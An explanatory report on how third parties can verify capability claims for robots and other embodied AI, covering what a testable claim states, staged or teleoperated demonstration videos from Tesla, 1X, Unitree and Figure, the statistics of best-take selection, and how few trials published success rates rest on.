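# How third parties can verify capability claims for embodied AI systems

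## What a capability claim about a robot says, and what it takes to check one

An embodied AI system senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. It works in a loop. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model picks an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors then measure the changed scene. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), states that completing a task depends on what happens to the objects, so a plausible plan or a sensible-looking movement is not enough.

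Developers have started sending robots into ordinary homes, although experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years. Most of what the public knows about these robots comes from developers' videos and figures from in-house trials. A capability claim is a statement that a named system does a named task, under stated conditions, at a stated rate and with a stated amount of human help. Announcements tend to omit some of these details, so an outsider checking a claim usually has to start by working out what the developer has committed to.

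### Basic terms

The policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Many current policies, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup into the drawer") and output robot movements. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), however, the general-purpose model GPT Astra ran a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen by calling ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, with no VLA in between.

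The embodiment is the particular body, with its sensors and grippers, that a policy controls. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of policies on physical robots, used four: a cheap single arm (the SO-101), a research-grade arm (the Franka), a two-armed rig and a walking humanoid (the Unitree G1).

A trial is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of trials that meet the full success rule for the task. The progress score also gives credit for part of the job. If a task has $K$ steps and the robot completes $s_n$ of them in trial $n$, then over $N$ trials

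$$\text{progress score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{s_n}{K}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues split the task of closing a laptop into four steps: start the lid moving, get it halfway down, get it nearly shut, and shut it. π0.5, driving the Franka arm, got the lid nearly shut in all 25 trials and fully shut in 17. The same trials gave a success rate of 68% and a progress score of 92%, and either figure would be accurate in an announcement.

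Teleoperation is control of a robot by a person at a distance, for all or part of a task. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a San Francisco woman who tried a $30-an-hour humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics and thought it did a solid job, while a human operator steered it remotely. Teleoperation is one kind of intervention, which is any human help during a trial or in service, even picking up a dropped fork. Fine-tuning is further training before the test, on examples from the test task or site. Before the laptop trials, people teleoperated the arm through 100 demonstrations at the test site, and every policy was trained on them.

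### The parts of a claim

A claim that an outsider can check has six parts: the system and its version, the task, the range of places and objects, what counts as success, the success rate and speed, and the amount of human help. If any part is missing, the developer can explain away any bad result.

If a claim doesn't name the software version, the robot's maker can answer a failed test by saying that the current software is better. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, showed a dishwasher demonstration on its Helix 02 model in January 2026 and by September was reporting home trials of Helix 2.5. A failure of either model would not have disproved claims about the other. The version also covers more than the neural network. Gao and colleagues point out that changing the control rate, or how much recent sensor history the policy receives, changes the system under test.

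If a task is loosely worded, a developer can claim success when only part of it worked. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested policies on flipping a pancake and serving it onto a plate. One policy flipped the pancake in all 23 of its trials but got it onto the plate in only 4. The claim "our robot flips pancakes" would be true of that policy, even though it usually failed to serve them.

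The range of places and objects matters just as much, because if a claim doesn't state it, any kitchen where the robot fails can be dismissed as unusual. A claim about "unseen" settings should also specify what was new to the robot. *π0.5* (2025), the paper on Physical Intelligence's model, reported success in three real homes absent from the training data. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes and called the result "zero-shot". As 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology desk, explains, that label covers the homes and the objects in them. The policy had already trained on the three chores in other places. Performance in new homes is worth testing, but a casual reader could easily take "zero-shot" to mean that the chores were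 new too.

Success rules matter because people watching the same trial can disagree about whether the robot succeeded. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team saw a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hover over the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two scored the trial a failure and one a success. Figure's much tighter rule for tidying a living room required all 13 to 15 toys to be put away and gave no partial credit.

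A capability claim also needs a success rate. The Decoder reports that in Figure's January demonstration the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 consecutive actions and no human intervention, but adds that there are no data on error rates. A single success could come from a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 or from one that succeeds once in 50. If the claim is only that the robot "can" load a dishwasher, no number of failures contradicts it. The claim also needs a time limit, because without one an attempt in which the robot gets stuck can't be counted as a failure. It should also state how second attempts are counted, since Gao and colleagues note that 90% success with retries is not the same result as 90% at the first attempt.

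The amount of human help is the part of a capability claim that is easiest to state in a misleading unit. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that the home robot Memo, made by the American company Sunday, carried out 121 laundry-folding jobs in 20 homes, with 99.8% of task time free of teleoperation. Because that percentage measures time, the share of jobs completed without help could be well below 99.8%. A short rescue at the one garment the robot can't manage may decide whether the whole job gets finished. Figure counted any human safety intervention as a failed trial, which is a stricter and clearer measure.

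Sunday has itself proposed a reporting standard called Solve. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), developers would state which tasks a robot does, in what setting they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs at a new site. A claim that met the standard as described would still need to state the system's version, what counts as a success, and the success rate.

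### The dishwasher example

Suppose a company announces: "our robot loads the dishwasher in homes it has never seen." The quote is invented, but Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), made a similar suggestion when he presented Helix 2.5 as an answer to whether a humanoid can "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work". Loading a dishwasher is a fair test of a robot. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* lists the difficulties: dishes in cluttered stacks, items that need turning or passing from hand to hand, slippery and fragile surfaces, racks that tolerate errors of about a centimetre, and a different load every time.

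As it stands, the sentence gives an evaluator almost nothing to refute. Here is one way to fill in the parts, using illustrative numbers. A company could reasonably choose other numbers, provided it chose them before the test.

| Part | As announced | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "our robot" | One robot model running one policy version, with no changes during the test |
| Task | "loads the dishwasher" | Move a sinkful of used dishes and cutlery into the racks and close the door |
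| Places and objects | "homes it has never seen" | Homes picked at random from a defined population, such as all households in one city with a standard dishwasher, using their own dishes; no training data from any of them |
| Success rule | Missing | Every item in a rack, nothing broken, door shut |
| Rate and speed | Missing | At least nine trials in ten, each within 30 minutes |
| Human help | Missing | None, remote or physical; the robot may retry by itself within the time limit |

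The claim is that this version of the robot loads the dishwasher unaided within 30 minutes at least nine times in ten, across a defined population of homes not used in its training.

*AutoEval* (2025), a paper on automating robot tests, supplies a formal way to write this down. A task definition $T$ assigns 1 to a final scene that counts as success and 0 to any other, and the starting scenes come from a stated distribution. For the dishwasher, draw a home at random from the population, then a load of dishes at random from what that household uses. The quantity of interest is

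$$p=\Pr\big(T(\text{scene when time runs out or the robot stops})=1\big),$$

and the claim is that $p\ge 0.9$. (A trial with any human help scores 0 whatever the scene looks like.) Writing it out exposes a choice that the English sentence conceals. This $p$ is an average over homes. A robot that always succeeds in nine homes out of ten and never succeeds in the tenth would satisfy the claim, to the annoyance of whoever lives in the tenth. A promise of nine in ten in every home is a different and much stronger claim, and checking it would take repeated trials in each home. The dishwasher example keeps to the average.

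### Confirmed, refuted or undecided

To test such a claim, an evaluator fixes a confidence level and then runs trials under the stated conditions. If the trials rule out a true success rate below nine in ten at that confidence level, the claim is confirmed. If they rule out a rate of nine in ten or higher, it is refuted. Otherwise it is undecided.

Neither one failed load nor one filmed success can settle a nine-in-ten claim. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would leave the dishwasher claim undecided, because by Gao and colleagues' calculation the true rate could still be as low as 83%. Refuting a claim can take less testing when the robot falls far short of it. Figure's home trials produced 237 successes in 420 attempts, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the company had claimed nine in ten for those chores, its own results would have refuted the claim.

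In the closest published test to the dishwasher example, Nguyen and colleagues had the G1 humanoid pick up a single plate and stand it in a dish rack, in kitchens in real Malaysian homes, with 150 seconds per trial. Each of five policies, fine-tuned on the task, had 25 trials. None of them ever succeeded, and their progress scores ranged from 1.6% to 33.6%. For those policies on the G1, this refutes a claim of nine successes in ten with one plate, and therefore with a full sink. It doesn't settle the claim for another company's robot running another policy, which would need its own test.

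A verdict can be undecided because the evaluator ran too few trials, tested a different software version from the one announced, or could not rule out a remote operator. An undecided verdict is neither a pass nor a fail, though developers will be tempted to read it as a pass and critics as a fail.

### Repeatability, validity and autonomy

People who dispute robot results often confuse three questions: whether the result is repeatable, whether the test measures the claimed ability, and whether the robot was acting on its own.

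A result is repeatable if running the test again gives roughly the same number. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy, which succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it again from the same starting positions, and it succeeded in none of 8. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark on a bank of low-cost arms, distinguishes between levels of repeatability. Anyone can rerun its software exactly. The scene at one robot station stays only moderately constant, because the light changes. It is unknown whether a result would carry over to a second station, since each task ran on only one.

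A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. If a company built a mock kitchen and had its robot load the same twelve plates into the same dishwasher every day, a stable 95% success rate would be a sound result, but only for that kitchen. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that new trials with the same kitchen, objects and cameras establish nothing about other conditions. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. In the RoboColosseum trials, π0.5 averaged 84% success on the Franka arm after training on demonstrations from the test site. In the benchmark's other track, where policies had no such preparation and evaluators set their own tasks, no system got above 13% in any category of task. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but the 84% clearly doesn't measure performance in unfamiliar places.

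Whether a robot acts autonomously is a separate question from whether it works in real conditions or can repeat its performance. The Tau housekeeper worked in a real home on real mess, and a second visit might well have gone as smoothly, but the visit provided no evidence of what the robot could do alone.

### Why this is harder than checking a language model

An evaluator can send a language model the same ten thousand questions overnight and repeat them exactly, even if the answers vary, but can't reproduce a sink full of dishes that precisely. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a Google robot model for humanoids, notes that physical trials never restart from identical states, and that small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can change a task's difficulty considerably. It therefore used between five and ten fixed starting layouts per task and repeated them for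 every comparison. Fixed layouts don't stop objects from wearing out, however. During the *ArmnetBench v0.1* trials, a medicine carton and a strip of velcro wore down. The team also discarded two trials because an operator had reset the scene incorrectly.

According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), a review of physical benchmarks, a person typically still arranges the scene before each trial, and careful protocols still rely on people to judge the outcome. *AutoEval* replaces the operator with a learned reset routine and a learned success detector for each task, which is feasible because its tasks have a single step. After a dishwasher trial, by contrast, someone must empty the racks, find more dirty dishes and pile them up again, varying the arrangement, but not too much. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators for a benchmark whose first study lasted 41 days. Trials can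 also endanger the equipment. For safety reasons, the same team halted one policy's drawer trials after a single attempt and another's microwave trials after nine.

The last difficulty is working out what produced a result, because a robot's score depends jointly on the policy, the body, the starting conditions and the room. Nvidia's policy GR00T N1.7 ranked first of five on the SO-101 arm and fourth on both the Franka and the two-armed rig. The tasks also changed with the bodies, so the bodies may not fully explain the difference in rank. Starting positions alone can make one policy look better than another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies with similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%. From three of the five starting positions both always succeeded, and from a fourth both mostly failed. An evaluator who gave one policy the easy starts and the other the hard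 ones would have reported a large difference. A developer disputing a bad result can nearly always blame the lighting, the gripper or the plates, sometimes correctly.

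## Demonstration videos and live shows

A developer filming a demonstration chooses the lighting, the gripper, the objects and which attempts to show. A good video is therefore poor evidence of a success rate, though it can be good evidence that the robot succeeded once. A single success is still informative if no robot has managed the task before. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, a report from a Boston trade show in May 2026, Charlie Kemp of the robot maker Hello Robot says that nobody really knows whether a robot can do something until it tries.

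Viewers tend to conclude much more than "once". In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot that pours a glass of wine. The hard part is pouring from any bottle into any glass in any room, which Levine considers much harder than one backflip on a stage. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, thinks a human shape makes the problem worse. People who watch a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a dancing person can do, and Hurst says many startups exploit this to raise money. (Both men have companies of their own to promote, but the point holds anyway.)

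Verifiers also need to know who or what is controlling the robot. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post drawing on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, lists three kinds of control: pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated. The same footage supports a different claim under each. If a person steers a robot through folding a shirt, the video proves that its hands and motors are good enough for the task, which is a real hardware achievement, but it proves nothing about the robot's policy.

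### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X that appeared to drive itself, stopping at red lights and pulling away on green. The video opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared it on Twitter. In the post, quoted by This Is Tucson, he wrote that the car drove through city streets and onto a highway with "no human input at all" and then found a parking spot. Musk also said the car had passed up a disabled space because it had read the sign.

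Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about a Tesla self-driving video in a sworn deposition in July 2022, for a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed a former Apple engineer. Reuters reported on the transcript the following January. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the Reuters story, *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), the car was not driving itself with technology that Tesla had deployed, and the system lacked abilities shown in the video, such as stopping at a red light. Boing Boing (2023) adds that the car was following a predetermined route and that human drivers intervened to take control. Even if no driver touched anything in the footage Tesla released, the interventions during filming contradict the impression that the car could drive without help.

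Xural's *Tesla's 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company's engineer testifies* quotes Elluswamy as saying that Tesla wanted to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. Musk had reportedly told staff that the publicity would present the video as a goal, but The Drive points out that the opening text describes the car only in the present tense. A caption reading "what we hope to build" would have made it an honest concept film. The actual caption instead claimed that the car could drive with no human help, which viewers had no way to check. A Tesla employee first publicly confirmed how the company had made the video more than six years after its release.

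### Robots with a person behind them

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, served drinks, danced, played games and chatted. Musk told the audience, "Whatever you can think of, it will do", and gave babysitting and dog-walking as examples, according to Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'*. Bloomberg (2024) quotes two professional investors who were impressed. One wrote to clients that Optimus "stole the show". The other, Gene Munster, admitted to having been "fooled" once the idea of remote control came up.

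The facts emerged within days, mostly from people's accounts. Benzinga relayed a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources said that Tesla employees had remotely overseen the robots' interactions with guests, while the robots walked unassisted using AI. An engineer told Robert Scoble, an attendee, that AI controlled the walking. When a guest asked the robot behind the bar whether someone was controlling it remotely, the voice coming from the robot replied that a human was assisting it that day.

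That reply is the best defence of the event. The Verge's *The Optimus robots at Tesla's Cybercab event were humans in disguise* argues that Tesla wasn't trying very hard to fool anyone, because the robots all had different voices and answered instantly with matching gestures, which would have been astonishing from a machine in a dim, noisy crowd. It also found that the guests didn't seem to feel betrayed. This defence is fair to a point, but telling the guests who ask is weak disclosure when the chief executive is on stage promising that the robot will do anything, and people who assess technology companies for a living missed the clues. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that Tesla responded to the controversy by posting another video.

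The event also shows why "autonomous" is too coarse a word for a whole robot. A policy controlled Optimus's walking, while a person spoke through it. It would apparently have been correct to claim that Optimus walked through a crowd autonomously, but not that it tended bar autonomously.

A year later the American-Norwegian company 1X launched NEO, a home humanoid priced at $20,000, or $499 a month. According to Fortune (2025), 1X called it the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot" and said it could do simple chores such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO and found that it took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, and that a person wearing a VR headset controlled it during every task (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo*, 2025).

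1X was open with Stern about the remote operation. In the Journal's video, a speaker identifies themselves as a remote operator in another room of the building. The company's launch video was also more careful than its critics tend to acknowledge. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO gets the door and puts away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that every action with the AI planner's text on screen was fully autonomous.

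1X's video labels only the autonomous scenes. A careful viewer could infer that a person may well have been steering in the others, but most viewers are not that careful. 1X's post of the video on X has drawn more than 69 million impressions, and its text carried no label. A caption on each teleoperated scene would have been clearer, though it would have made the video somewhat less exciting.

A company can legitimately show teleoperation if it does so openly, because teleoperation is part of how the product works. The Journal explains that recordings of the robot under remote control become training data for the model meant to replace the operator, and 1X offers buyers remote help from its staff with chores that NEO hasn't learned.

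### Unitree's H2-X

On 21 October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a humanoid it markets for security and rescue. Taken at face value, the launch video suggests that the robot can do a bodyguard's work: it leaps from a platform about four metres high and rolls back onto its feet, kicks in a car door, disarms a man with a knife, pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a vehicle and lifts a car off someone trapped underneath.

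Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* notes that the robot raises only the front end of the car, that the trapped person is a dummy, and that both vehicle rescues use props. Unitree advertised a maximum endurance of about eight hours, but according to an on-screen caption, that figure is for standing. The company also hasn't disclosed whether the robot was acting autonomously, under remote control or from a script. This is the main question for a bodyguard robot, because the job is largely deciding when to step in.

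The next day an H2-X performed kung fu at a conference in Hangzhou that Unitree hosted with its partners. It attempted a side flip, landed badly and fell, and its lower leg came off. Spectators' footage spread on social media. Unitree had not commented publicly when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) was published three days later.

The live show offered an attempt whose outcome Unitree could not edit out, which the launch video could not offer. But the fall doesn't show that the launch video was fake, and Unitree had never stated a success rate for flips.

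Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged the general problem at the same conference. According to 观察者网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), Wang said that just because a model can generate an instruction doesn't mean a robot can carry it out accurately, because sensor readings and motor movements both drift from the model's predictions, especially when the robot touches things. Unitree's shares rose 20% the day after the fall, so it doesn't seem to have deterred investors.

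None of this matters to some customers. 观察者网 cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that research and education, performances and displays, and government data collection together accounted for 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. A theme park that wants a robot to do kung fu on a stage can reasonably buy one based on a kung fu video, but the same video is poor evidence for a buyer who wants a guard.

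### Six ways to mislead with footage

These cases involve several different tricks, and a live audience is a defence against only some of them.

| Method | What viewers don't learn | Does a live, uncut show prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed teleoperation | A person is making the decisions | No |
| Scripted motion | The robot can't respond to changes | Only if someone changes the scene |
| Choosing the best take | How many attempts failed | Yes, apart from failures in rehearsal |
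| Speeding up footage | How slow the robot is | Yes |
| Preparing the scene | How narrow the working conditions are | Only if outsiders pick the place or objects |
| A claim that goes beyond the footage | What the robot hasn't done | No |

快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) reports that Musk told a summit on 18 November 2026 that most humanoid demonstrations were prearranged. He proposed a test for scripted motion in which a robot is asked to pick up an apple from a table and the table is then moved, after which the robot may no longer find the apple. Five days later, Figure's Brett Adcock posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 doing this test. The robot picks up the apple and puts it back, a member of staff moves the table, and the robot walks over and picks up the apple again.

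Passing the apple test rules out a script, because a robot replaying fixed movements would miss the apple. It doesn't rule out teleoperation, since a person with a headset would find the apple easily. 快科技 similarly notes that the clip can't independently establish that the robot was fully autonomous or that it could cope with every unfamiliar setting. The clip is also only 41 seconds long, short enough to film repeatedly until the robot succeeds.

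Sped-up footage is the easiest trick to counter, because the maker only has to state the playback speed. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that robots are usually very slow, partly for safety, and that companies sometimes disclose that a video runs at two or four times normal speed. At four times normal speed, the shirt task that took NEO two minutes would appear to take 30 seconds, which could make an impractically slow robot look useful.

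Preparing the scene is harder to spot. Patel recommends asking whether the robot is in a completely new place or repeating a task where it learned to do it. A viewer usually can't tell from the video, since a kitchen where the robot has practised for three months looks like any other kitchen. Tesla's predetermined route was an example of such preparation.

In the last method, the footage may be genuine, but the claim exaggerates what it shows. As far as anyone knows, Unitree's H2-X did stand the dummy's car up on its back wheels, but "lifts cars" overstates this, and the overstatement came as much from headlines as from Unitree. Del Rey (2025) described a similar gap in Figure's work with the carmaker BMW, where company videos and Adcock's comments gave the impression that a new era of manufacturing had begun. A third party can detect such gaps by writing down what the footage shows and what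 is claimed, then comparing the two.

### The arithmetic of the best take

Choosing the best take deserves some mathematics, because its effect is larger than most people expect. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and attempts don't affect one another, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A robot that succeeds one time in five has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes ($1-0.8^{20}$). Its developer can then post only the flawless take. For a robot that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a 99% chance of a good take requires filming 459 attempts. At four minutes each, that is about 31 hours of filming, plus the time to reset the scene, which a well-funded company can easily afford.

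How much a viewer can learn from a successful clip depends on how many attempts the developer had to choose from. For example, a strong robot might succeed 95% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. If each gets a single attempt, announced in advance, the strong robot is 4.75 times as likely to succeed (0.95 divided by 0.2), so a success is decent evidence that the robot is strong. If each gets 20 private attempts and the developer posts the best, the strong robot is practically certain to produce a successful clip and the weak one has a 99% chance. The ratio drops to about 1.01, so a viewer who knows that the clip is the best of 20 learns almost nothing about which robot it shows.

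The developer could fix most of the problem of selective footage by adding a line that states how many takes were filmed and how many worked. "Take 1 of 1" and "the best of 20, of which 4 worked" describe very different robots, but the footage could be identical. Viewers would have to trust the line, but the developer would at least be making a specific claim that could be shown to be false.

A long, unbroken take is also better evidence of reliability than a five-second clip. Figure's January dishwasher video had 61 consecutive actions. If the robot got each action right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure ruined the take, it would complete all 61 with probability $0.9^{61}$, or about 0.16%. Even with 20 takes, it would have only a 3% chance of a clean run. So unless Figure filmed a great many takes, its robot was probably doing better than 90% per action in that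 kitchen. The estimate is rough, because real robots retry failed grasps and real errors come in clusters. The video is much weaker evidence that the robot can reliably finish the whole job, since at 97% per action it would still complete only about one load in six.

A developer can improve its odds further by editing. If the crew can cut between actions, it needs one good take of each action rather than one good take of all 61, and the robot with 90% reliability will finish the video in an afternoon. It therefore matters a lot to viewers whether a long video has cuts.

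### Figure's package-sorting livestream

The best way to counter selection is to announce an attempt in advance and then show all of it. Figure did something close to this in May 2026. Robotics veteran Scott Walter publicly demanded proof that a humanoid could work an eight-hour shift autonomously. Figure's CEO, Adcock, replied that the company's robots already did so every day and, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026), promised a livestream for the next day.

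The stream showed three humanoids picking up packages and placing them on a moving belt with the barcode turned the right way for scanning. It passed 3 million views in its first 24 hours. By the time Adcock spoke to Bloomberg Television that Friday, the robots had been sorting for around 50 hours and had handled close to 60,000 packages, with almost no downtime and no intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026). All of these figures are Adcock's. They are at least consistent with each other, since 50 hours divided by 60,000 packages gives three seconds per package, the speed Adcock quoted. Anyone could check that speed by timing the robots in the stream.

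Viewers soon suspected a hidden operator because they had noticed odd hand gestures that looked human. Adcock answered that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the Helix 02 software was running entirely on board the robots. He said the robot made the gesture every time it turned left for a package, to move its left hand out of the way.

This is a better reply than a bare denial, because viewers can check the stream to see whether the robot makes the gesture every time. But the gesture was not strong evidence either way. A policy trained on recordings of teleoperation can pick up the operators' mannerisms, and a human operator with a habit could also repeat a gesture with perfect regularity. Fortune (2025) covered a similar case in December 2025, when an Optimus robot in Miami made a movement like someone taking off a headset and then fell over. Many people concluded that a human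 had been operating it remotely, but the cause remains unknown.

The demonstration's fifty-hour length makes teleoperation less practical, but falls well short of proving that no one was operating the robot. Sorting a package every three seconds is tiring, so a company faking it would need shifts of operators who all kept quiet afterwards. The risk that one would talk is real, since that is how the truth came out about both the Tesla car and the robots at "We, Robot". Ruling out an operator requires access to the robot and its network connections, which footage does not provide.

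The stream can establish endurance. If a system had a breakdown needing human help once every ten hours on average, at random times, its chance of running for 50 hours without one would be $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If Adcock's account of the 50 hours is right, Figure's system was almost certainly more dependable than that, at least on this task. Figure couldn't have run the stream 20 times and posted the best one, because the public was watching the first.

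However, the robots worked in rotation. Each one runs for about four hours on a battery, then signals for a replacement and walks off to charge while another takes over. Walter had asked about an eight-hour shift. The stream showed a workstation that stayed busy for much longer than that, which may be all a warehouse operator cares about, but it didn't show one robot working for eight hours straight.

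Figure AI also gave no success rate with the stream. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard watched it and saw packages go onto the belt with the barcode facing the wrong way and one package get knocked off. Adcock told Bloomberg that the company's goal was a 90% success rate at flipping packages for scanning, which suggests that the robots were then below that rate. The figure of 60,000 packages in 50 hours counts all packages handled, including any handled incorrectly. If every package needed flipping, even a 90% success rate would have meant about 6,000 errors.

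An outsider could score the footage by setting a rule for what counts as a correct placement, picking hours of the recording at random, and counting successes and failures. That would give a success rate for these packages on this belt, without Figure choosing which attempts to include. The rate still wouldn't measure performance across a whole logistics centre. Howard noted that the robots were doing one small part of package sorting, without the wider range of objects and exceptions that such a centre handles.

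### How often makers label autonomy

Patel advises viewers to take a demonstration "with a very big pinch of salt" unless the company explicitly says that the robot is completely autonomous. At the Boston trade show, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, estimated that most of the humanoids people see are either under remote control or following very specific paths. If he is right, viewers should be less confident in a demonstration when the company doesn't say how the robot is controlled.

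Makers often don't state whether the robot in a video is autonomous. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers, and the makers' pages about them, for statements about autonomy. Three videos, all from Figure, had a statement that the robot was autonomous. One, from AGIBOT, had partial labels. Five had no statement: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH. Token Runner did not check 1X's video because it had no captions, although the two labelled scenes that Brownlee described would put it in the partial group. No maker in the count stated when a person was steering.

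Ten videos is a small sample, and one company accounts for every full label, so the count can't support an estimate for the industry. Makers' labelling also varies from one post to the next. Unitree labelled a post on 7 September "Fully Autonomous" but launched the H2-X six weeks later without any such label. The omission doesn't prove that someone was steering the H2-X, but the earlier post shows that Unitree was already familiar with such labels.

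A label is still only the company's own claim. Adcock called the apple clip "zero shot and fully autonomous", and Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. A label is useful because it commits the company to a claim that later evidence could contradict. Tesla's 2016 video had an unusually clear label, and it took a lawsuit to reveal that the label was wrong.

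## Trials run by the developer, and how many trials a claim needs

To state a success rate, a developer has to run its robot many times and count the successes. Research papers and company announcements report these in-house trials, which are better evidence than a video because failures are supposed to count too. An outsider still has to judge whether there were enough trials to support the claim and whether the developer made choices that raised the score.

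### What papers disclose

Most robotics teams run few trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on VLAs and similar policies and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials for each policy on each task. None of the 13 gave a confidence interval, which is a range calculated from the trials by a method that captures the true success rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Physical Intelligence ran about ten trials per task for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Nvidia ran 15 for GR00T N1, three with each of five objects. The Mobile ALOHA team, which built a two-armed robot on wheels, ran 20 trials on most tasks but only five on cooking shrimp, presumably because each trial uses up shrimp.

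A large total can still mean few trials per task. Google ran about 6,000 trials for RT-2, an early VLA, but spread them over so many tasks that each got around 10 to 15. Those trials can support a claim about the average across all the tasks, but they are weak evidence about any one of them.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of the 89 that tested a physical robot, 70 state how many real trials their success rates rest on and 19 don't. Of those 70, 39 give the number for each task or condition, and among these the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. Across all 113 papers, about two thirds of those published since 2025 state a count, up from three fifths of earlier ones, but the counts themselves haven't grown. These shares are lower bounds, because Abuelsamen may have missed counts that some papers do state.

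A reader can't tell how precise a success rate is without knowing the number of trials. A rate of 80% could mean 4 successes in 5 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96%. It could also mean 400 in 500, which narrows the range to between 76% and 83%. Even when teams report the number of trials, their rates are hard to compare because they define success differently. Abuelsamen found a success rule in 98 of the 113 papers, and no two rules were the same.

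### Choices that raise a score

Training a policy produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and some work better than others. The natural way to choose one is to test several and keep the best. But the winning score is a misleading one to publish, because it probably reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets 20 trials. The best of them will score 85% or more about two times in three, and 90% or more about three times in ten. The developer can avoid this problem with relatively little work by running the chosen checkpoint again on fresh trials and publishing only those results.

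Undisclosed retries can have an even larger effect. If a robot succeeds at 70% of its attempts, and a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, allowing one retry per trial raises its success rate to 91%.

Generous time limits work in much the same way, and there is some direct evidence of this. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, reports that robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, the reverse of what the team expected. The simulator stopped each trial at a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the physical trials. When the team applied the simulator's cutoff to the physical trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

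A developer can also tune the scene to suit the robot, perhaps without realising it. Arkhangelskiy tested four policies that moved objects from one bin to another, all trained on demonstrations from the same robot station. The camera and the destination bin each changed sides between trials. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 had a completion rate of 58% when both were on the same side, but 36% when they were on opposite sides and one bin partly blocked the camera's view of the other. The other three policies' rates fell by between 3 and 6 percentage points. If Nvidia had run the trials itself and left the camera in the better place, it could have truthfully reported 58%.

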